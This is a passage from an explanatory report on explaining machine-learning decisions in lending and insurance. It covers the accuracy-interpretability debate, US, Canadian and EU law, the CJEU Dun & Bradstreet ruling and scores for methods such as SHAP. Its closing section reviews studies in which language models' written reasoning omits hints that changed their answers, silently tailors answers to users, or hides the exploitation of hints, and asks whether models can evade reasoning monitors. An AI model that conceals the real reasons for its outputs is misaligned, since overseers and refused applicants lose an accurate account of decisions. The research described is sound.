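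Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also write that advanced models can predict better but often "come at the expense of explainability". DARPA made a similar claim in its 2016 call for research on explainable AI, describing an inherent tension between predictive performance and explainability. It included a chart of the two qualities, with deep learning at one end, accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees at the other.

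The chart illustrated a problem that DARPA wanted researchers to overcome and did not show experimental results. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin called it a "fictional depiction" and objected that it was not based on any particular dataset. She also doubted that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 would be fair.

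By 2023 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes technical rules for EU banks, had described a similar trade-off in a report on using machine learning to calculate capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the report for the trade-off. In their summary, complex models may perform better but are harder to explain, and banks should find a balance by avoiding unnecessary complexity. There is no direct evidence that the EBA took the idea from DARPA, and many people would have thought it obvious without seeing a chart.

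In a 2019 paper, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wrote that with structured data and meaningful inputs, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She added that a readable model can be more accurate because people can see and fix its errors.

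Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite this paper only for its point that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful. They do not report its argument about accuracy, although it bears directly on their main recommendation. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) compared black-box and readable models on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy on almost 70% of them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite it only for the idea that people can follow about seven rules at once.

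The opposing view appears only in footnotes. One cites a 2023 report from Canada's bank regulator and the Global Risk Institute for the "alternative view" that complex models may not always predict better. Another cites a 2025 study by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues, who proposed constraining a model's internal logic to improve both its credit predictions and its interpretability. Someone who read only the main text would think that the experts agreed.

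Lenders and insurers usually work with tables that have a row for each customer, and recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin on this kind of data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can see how the prediction changes with income or age. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

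Even if there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, black boxes can sometimes be more accurate, as they were on roughly 30% of Candelon and colleagues' datasets. The accuracy gap may also be growing on small datasets. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Nobody can read TabPFN as they would a decision tree. For text and images, often no readable model comes close to the accuracy of black boxes.

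A bank cannot know whether an explainable model will be less accurate until it tries both kinds of model on its own data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They would waive the usual explainability standards only for a model that was "unambiguously and significantly better" and fell only slightly short of those standards. If regulators enforced that test, the mistaken impression that accuracy and explainability always trade off would do little damage. The risk is that a bank cites the trade-off as settled and never builds the simple model.

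### What firms have to do now

Neither the IAIS's paper nor the FSI's is binding, and the rules that firms face vary a good deal, even among regulators with similar concerns. For example, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not allow firms to consider an outside supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it, whereas Japan's regulator accepts that firms may have to validate such models with the best information available.

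Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, will soon change its rules on model risk. It issued the final guideline on 11 September 2025, three days after the FSI paper came out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had therefore worked from a 2023 draft, and worried that deep learning models might not be able to meet a strict reading of the draft's explainability requirement.

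OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, is more flexible. Firms should decide how much explainability a model needs when they propose it, set requirements during development, and have an independent reviewer confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". The requirements may depend on the model's purpose and its effect on customers. OSFI added guidance on explainability for each stage of a model's life after firms asked for more. The guideline does not name SHAP, LIME or any other method, so it won't go out of date when better ones appear. It also doesn't tell the reviewer to check that an explanation is faithful to the model. If a firm records that SHAP makes its model explainable, the reviewer may not check whether the SHAP values are right.

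The United States has moved towards lighter supervision. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Is Dead* (2026), a commentary for risk managers, the new guidance states that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" and excludes generative and agentic AI.

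The agencies also withdrew a handbook for examiners issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). That handbook was the FSI paper's most specific American source on explainability. In it, the OCC had asked banks to determine whether the explainability of a hard-to-evaluate model was appropriate for its use. Both US documents that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed in September 2025 had therefore lapsed within eight months, so their paper is out of date on US guidance.

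In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework covers model risk, testing and documentation (OCC, 2026), but Newsroom America reports that it is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks.

A lender that refuses credit has a statutory duty to give the specific principal reasons, and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require percentages, so a lender can comply without converting Shapley values into them.

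A lender still needs a baseline to choose the reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable baselines for scoring systems that award points for each factor. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for payment history and 30 for income. If people who just passed average 30 and 45, she is 10 points short on payment history and 15 short on income, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 45 and 50, she is 25 short on payment history and 20 short on income, so payment history is the main reason.

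Regulators wrote those two methods for scorecards, in which each factor has its own points. Complex models have no such points, which is one reason lenders turn to SHAP. Lenders then have to choose a baseline with less specific instructions, and they don't have to disclose their choice in the refusal letter. Under the same interpretation, they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write only "income".

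## What European law asks of explanations and how it is described

European lenders must comply with two laws that require more explanation than the American credit rules do but are worded more vaguely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, governs AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as "high-risk", including those for credit scoring.

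### Who owes an explanation to whom

The GDPR places the duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides how and why to use someone's data. The AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a software company sells a scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
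|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | The person whose data it uses | Notice of automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| GDPR Article 15 | Controller | The same person, on request | The same information, and access to the data |
| GDPR Article 22 | Controller | Anyone facing a significant decision that is solely automated | No such decision without a contract, a law or consent that allows it; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest it |
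| AI Act Article 11 | Provider | Regulators | Technical documentation of the system's design and logic |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to use properly, with instructions |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits and interpret its output |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

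None of these provisions names an explanation method. The GDPR's articles do not contain the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" among the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. Recitals guide courts but are not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. According to Nannini and colleagues, some experts thought the GDPR provided a workable framework for explaining automated decisions, while others found it too vague to apply.

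Article 86 of the AI Act explicitly provides a right to an explanation, and it covers some people whom the GDPR may miss. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Springlex's *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision* (2024), refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. If a loan officer looked at an applicant's score and then signed the refusal, the applicant might have no claim under Article 22 but a good one under Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that these conditions may limit the article's practical impact.

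The provisions don't explicitly require explanations to be faithful either. The closest requirement is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text of the law, which requires instructions for use to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This standard applies only to the instructions, so a provider could correctly write that its system produces SHAP values for every applicant without checking whether those values reflect what the model did. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which Article 13 does not define.

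Article 14 has similar qualifiers. Providers must enable overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* shows that the Act mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account. Someone can also interpret an output correctly without an explanation. A loan officer who knows that 70% of applicants with a certain score default has interpreted the score correctly, even without knowing why a particular applicant received it.

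### When the AI Act's duties apply

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14, along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

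Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not mention it. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which everything without a special date applies from 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates. Europeans therefore already have a formal right to an explanation under the AI Act.

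It is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because it covers the output of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those legislators postponed. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Under Article 111, also amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would also exempt the bank from Article 86 for a credit model that went on sale in November 2027, until somebody significantly redesigned the model. According to the preamble to the amendments, new copies of the same model would be exempt too. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

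Smaller changes also affect explanations. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments simplify documentation for smaller firms. Employers must support the learning of staff who work with AI, but no longer have to ensure that those staff know enough about it. Article 14 depends on these staff to interpret outputs correctly.

### A refused phone contract

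For now, a European applicant's best claim is under the GDPR, and a case about a phone contract has made that claim much stronger. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied, however, showed her to have very good credit standing.

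The data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself. The company went to court, claiming trade secrets, and lost in 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but officials there decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told her nothing more. She challenged that decision too, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list was demanding:

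- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese judges worried that without a way to check, the right would be worthless because a company could give false information. They asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

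In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, relying partly on Recital 71. A controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, which amounts to requiring a faithful explanation. The court told the company to explain how it had reached the assessment that counted against CK, and said that complexity did not excuse a controller from explaining.

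The court judged an explanation's usefulness by whether it lets the person give her side and contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not, by itself, have given CK an explanation.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and a list of SHAP percentages would not provide it. The Court offered this as one thing that the Viennese court "could" find sufficient, so it would be wrong to write that the Court requires counterfactuals. The judgment does not cite any technical research.

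Unlike Wachter and colleagues, the Court also did not ask for the *smallest* change. Suppose either a different address or a different sex would have got CK her contract. A company that had to report only one change could choose the address, and she would not learn that she had grounds to complain of sex discrimination. If it had to report the effect of varying each kind of data, she would find out.

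The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the judgment. It says the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment mentions only which data were used. This may be a translation issue, since the language of the case was German and the English text is provisional. The difference is probably harmless because the judgment elsewhere requires an account of the procedure, but a company that wants to disclose less might prefer the narrower wording.

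The Court of Justice did not go as far as the Viennese judges wanted. CK may verify that the data about her are correct, but the Court did not give her a right to enough information to verify the explanation itself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant can see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. An authority that has the real formula is well placed to notice a false explanation, but the judgment does not set out a test for identifying one.

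### How explainability fared in the drafting of the AI Act

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI made "explicability" one of its ethical principles. In April 2021, Article 13 of the Commission's draft AI Act turned part of this into a legal requirement that high-risk systems be sufficiently transparent. Nannini and colleagues followed the text over the next 19 months.

Committees of the European Parliament tried to strengthen the draft AI Act. In April 2022, two of them proposed that the Commission could enter a provider's premises and ask for explanations of how the provider used AI. In September, the legal affairs committee went further and proposed an individual right to an explanation covering the decision procedure, the main parameters and the input data. It also proposed letting people go to court and rewriting Article 13 to help end users understand how a system worked.

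The version that member states' representatives presented on 25 November 2022 left these proposals out. It added detail on instructions for use and log-keeping but weakened Article 14, making interpretation methods something overseers might consult. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the changes shifted the emphasis from people who wanted explanations to organisations that had to keep records.

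The 2023 study was written early that year, before the final negotiations on the AI Act, and the individual right to an explanation was later restored as Article 86. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), claims some of the credit for this. The contribution from AlgoSoc describes the right as having entered the Act "relatively quietly". Because the 2023 study describes a draft, it is not evidence that the Act now gives individuals no right to an explanation.

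The right was also less specific when it returned. The legal affairs committee would have entitled a refused applicant to the main parameters of the decision and the input data. Article 86 entitles the applicant to the "main elements" of the decision, which might not include those things. A bank could say that the main element was a low credit score, and the two sides would then have to argue about whether that explanation was meaningful.

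### British guidance and the missing standards

The guidance that Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020 is much more specific about methods than either EU law. An annex describes LIME and SHAP and lists weaknesses of each, including that LIME depends on how the user defines the neighbourhood of the case, and that SHAP takes a lot of computation and treats inputs as unrelated. The international insurance supervisors left most of these caveats out five years later.

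In the EU, technical standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail. In December 2022, the Commission drafted a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to accompany the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC can write their own or adopt those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

When Nannini and colleagues looked, there were few explainability standards to adopt. A 2020 ISO/IEC report treated explainability as a way to reduce AI systems' vulnerabilities and surveyed the available methods. A specification on explainability for different audiences was due in 2024, and another document was to classify the kinds of information that make a system transparent. The engineering association IEEE was working on requirements for recognising a system as explainable, but it had not yet published its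 guide to explanation methods, which it had expected to release in 2022.

ISO and the IEC published the explainability specification in 2025. It describes methods, but European providers cannot tell from it alone which one the law will accept. In July 2026, EU legislators were still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

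Without standards, a provider might look for advice in the research literature. Sovrano and colleagues, whose generous ratings of SHAP came up earlier, seem to offer it directly. They score ten methods between 0 and 1 on how well each suits each part of the Act. They chose methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys.

One of the three, a legal expert, helped translate each article into properties that an explanation should have. In their reading, Article 86 requires explanations that cite every factor that influenced the output (no false negatives) and no others (no false positives), stay stable when the input barely changes, and are short. It also partly requires that they be hard to manipulate. The article itself requires only that explanations be clear and meaningful, so most of this is interpretation, though sensible.

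The ratings, which the researchers revised from ChatGPT's drafts, run from 1 to 5 for each property. For a method whose explanations are of the right kind, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s r_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

- $n$ is the number of categories that the article covers. Article 86 has three: faithfulness, robustness and complexity.
- $w_i$ is the method's average in category $i$.
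- $r_s$ is the method's rating on property $s$, divided by 5.
- $\lambda_s$ is the legal weight of that property: 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required.

A method scores zero if it gives the wrong kind of explanation. For example, Article 86 concerns individual decisions, so a chart of a model's average behaviour does not qualify.

For Article 86, SHAP scores 0.80, the highest of any method. This is the mean of its scores for faithfulness (two ratings of 5, which become 1), robustness (two ratings of 4, which become 0.8) and brevity (a rating of 3, which becomes 0.6). The table compares SHAP with five other methods, including Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output; RuleSHAP, which extracts rules with help from SHAP; DiCE, which generates counterfactuals; and CEM, which looks for the smallest set of features whose presence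 or absence would settle the outcome.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Hard to manipulate | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| SHAP with 3 in place of each 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |

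SHAP's clear lead depends on its two scores of 5. A 3 for each seems at least as defensible, because exact Shapley values can give weight to factors that had no effect on a decision and miss ones that did. With 3s, as the last row shows, SHAP ties with RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE and scores 0.01 below Anchors, a gap too small to make Anchors the winner.

A milder correction, to two 4s, would not change the order for Article 86, where SHAP would still lead with 0.73. SHAP's lead is weaker for the technical documentation under Article 11, where it scores 0.76 against RuleSHAP's 0.73. Replacing the 5s with 4s there lowers SHAP's score to 0.71, behind RuleSHAP.

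Sovrano and colleagues tested whether their rankings were robust by varying the legal weights, but not the ratings. The order stayed the same when they moved each weight by up to 0.2 in either direction. For SHAP under Article 86, changing the weights could not have changed the result, because its ratings within each category are identical and their average is the same whatever the weights.

The paper states that its scores "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance", but later states that a score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". A hurried compliance officer could easily turn that into "SHAP is 80% compliant with Article 86". The arithmetic doesn't support reading the scores as percentages, because a rating of 1, which means that a method lacks the property altogether, still contributes 0.2. A method with none of the required properties would therefore count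 as 20% aligned.

Sovrano and colleagues also excluded inherently interpretable models from their ranking, so a bank cannot learn from it that its best option is to replace the black box. DiCE, which produces something like the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK, ranks well below SHAP, largely because it gets the lowest possible rating for stability. Two runs of DiCE can produce different counterfactuals, but both may be true, and that is a smaller problem for an applicant than getting the same wrong reasons every time.

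The paper includes every rating and the whole formula, so readers can redo the calculations. It also calls for lawyers and engineers to test the scores on real systems.

### When technical papers overstate the law

Claims can also become stronger as they pass from law into research. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations from the Vector Institute in Toronto, says that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights "establishes interpretability as a fundamental civil right". The Blueprint was a non-binding policy document from 2022 and created no enforceable right.

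Both the subject and the legal force changed. Nannini and colleagues summarize the Blueprint as calling for notice and a valid explanation of automated decisions, adapted to the audience and the level of risk. By Ramachandram and colleagues' definitions, the Blueprint was about explainability (giving reasons for a decision) rather than interpretability (how easily a person can understand the logic inside a model).

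They also call the AI Act "proposed" a year after it entered into force, and write that providers must make their systems interpretable by the people affected, although Article 13 is about deployers. On the same pages, however, they correctly report the individual right to clear and meaningful explanations, and point out that few regulations define what counts as a sufficient explanation.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a more common claim, that the AI Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, citing a web page about Article 86. That article requires a deployer to explain a decision but does not explicitly require the model to be explainable, and it did not yet apply when the paper came out in May 2026. Sovrano and colleagues similarly write in their introduction that new laws are "implicitly requiring" the use of explainable AI.

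There is a good case that the Act's duties, taken together, come close to requiring that somebody be able to explain the system. A bank cannot describe the main elements of a decision without knowing what they were, and if the decision followed a black-box score, the bank needs some way to account for that score. Article 13 obliges the provider to help by making the output interpretable.

The history of the GDPR also supports this reading. In 2018, the claim that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation went beyond the wording of its articles. Seven years later, the Court of Justice found that right in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and it may well read "clear and meaningful explanations" just as generously. A court could not uphold the claim about the Blueprint in the same way, because the Blueprint was never law.

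Even on the generous reading, "mandates explainability" leaves out part of what Article 86 requires. A refused credit applicant is also entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, such as whether the loan officer could have overruled the score. A developer who knew only that phrase might think adding SHAP to the credit model was enough, but SHAP does not provide this information, because it depends on the bank's procedures and not on the model.

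## What tests show about language models' stated reasoning and internal features

SHAP divides one credit score among a few columns, such as income and length of employment. Suppose the bank instead has a language model read the applicant's whole file and write the decision. The model receives the file as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as columns. It writes its reply one token at a time, taking in everything it has written so far.

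Feature attribution works poorly for language models. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for even 30 inputs, and a one-page letter from a loan applicant has several hundred tokens. Deleting a word can also change what the others mean, as when removing "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses the claim. Even accurate scores would be hard to interpret. A high score for "divorced" could mean that the model counted the divorce against the applicant, or only that it repeated the word in a summary of her file.

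People who want to know why a language model gave an answer therefore mostly turn to other evidence. The easiest to get is the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Mechanistic interpretability provides another kind by locating features inside the model and the connections between them. Companies and governments have begun to rely on both kinds of evidence, and researchers have tested both.

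### Planting a hint

To check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers need a case in which they already know part of the true reason for its answer. The hint test, which goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), creates such a case. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues added biases to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or a pattern in the positions of the answers. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

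Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

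The result is the share of cases from step 3 that pass step 4. The test covers only answers that a hint changed, and it checks the reasoning behind them for only one possible omission, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of everything the model writes is unfaithful.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that hints attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog shifted the answers of open models even when the prompt said the source was inaccurate. One small model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This reasoning is poor, but it would pass the hint test because it acknowledges the hint.

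Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an explanation that looks thorough is not necessarily faithful. In another experiment, models that learned in training to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

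At least one research paper has already cited these findings imprecisely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the Anthropic study for the claim that such models state their reliance on hints "less than 20% of the time", which is lower than either average. Chen and colleagues wrote that the rate was *often* below 20%, across many combinations of model and hint.

### What the newer rates depend on

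The models Young tested did better, acknowledging the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

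| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

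The two procedures differ most when the prompt includes a professor's opinion, presumably because a model's stated reasoning can mention that opinion and then justify the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts that mention as an acknowledgement. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 models under one procedure and first under the other.

For DeepSeek-R1, Young's two procedures gave acknowledgement rates of 74.8% and 94.8%, compared with Anthropic's 39%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed. A policy writer could cite a real source for any of the three figures.

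In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of an influence appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a bank sends applicants only the final answer, an auditor who reads the reasoning may learn of an influence that the applicants never hear about.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, with cues that revealed the user's preferences. For example, a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees came with emails or browsing history that showed the user's politics. The model's reasoning passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

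On all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning mentioned this decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. The reasoning also mentioned the decision less often when the material came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed this latter gap by at most 7 points.

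A bank's AI agent would collect much of an applicant's file through tools, so this is closer to lending than an exam question is. Gema and colleagues also count how often an answer follows the preference without any record of the decision:

$$\text{silent rate}=\text{rate of following}\times(1-\text{rate of recording})$$

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those say so in the reasoning, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without saying so in the reasoning.

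Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025), researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Both of these models did badly in Anthropic's hint test, but the results are compatible because that test measures how often a model fails to mention a hint that changed its answer, not how often it contradicts itself on ordinary questions.

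*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more positive evidence. It measures whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict what the first will do in similar cases. If a bank's model explains that it refused an applicant because of her low balance, the second model should predict that it would approve a similar applicant with more money. The explanations helped for every model tested, and the best ones corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to 80%, for example. The finding also held for chains of thought. An explanation can evidently leave out a hint and still contain useful information about how the model behaves.

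### Reasoning that the model needs

Defenders of monitoring chains of thought reply that the hint test is an unfavourable case. A capable model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, especially with a hint. On a hard problem, a long calculation may have to pass through the text because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

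Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by deleting a step or inserting an error. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors and concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the written steps matter.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses deletion on simple artificial tasks. When a film review contained conflicting opinions, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", removing a step changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for three models, one of them Claude Opus. On multi-step arithmetic, the rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 43%. A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its written steps at least 66% of the time on every task, and 100% of the time when the review contained a single cue. Dependence on written reasoning therefore varies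 with the model as well as the task, so it can't be inferred from the task's difficulty alone.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models reached opposite answers to the same question on different occasions, the steps they wrote were still highly similar. If the same steps can lead to either answer, something other than those steps must determine which one the model gives. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

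A model can also depend on its written reasoning even when the words don't describe what it computed. Each additional token gives the network another round of computation, which could help even if the text were irrelevant. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish this kind of unfaithfulness from after-the-fact justification. They add a third kind, in which the exact wording carries information that a reader would not notice, and match each kind with a test. Hints can reveal after-the-fact justification, and deleting steps can show whether the answer depends on them. Rewording the text can show whether the model relied on the exact phrasing, since its performance should drop if it did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published results on the quality of their models' reasoning, but Davies and Bearman found that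 none reports a full set of these tests.

The defence also relies on models continuing to need their written steps, and that need may shrink. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as the underlying network gets better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

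According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without one. Anthropic has found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models in internal tests, so the trend differs between measures. But a rate from 2025, whether high or low, is poor evidence about a model released in late 2026.

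### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to examine the model's computation directly. Rumbelow, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems behave. This is what researchers hope to achieve, but a policy document could easily present it as something they can already do.

A neural network consists largely of *neurons*, small units that each output a number. A single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. A popular explanation for such neurons, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts than neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons.

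A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one point in the network. For each token this gives a long list of numbers, $x$.
2. Train a second, much smaller network to rewrite $x$ as a combination of internal features, using only a few of the many thousands available.
3. Look at the passages in which an internal feature is strongest, and give it a label such as "divorce".
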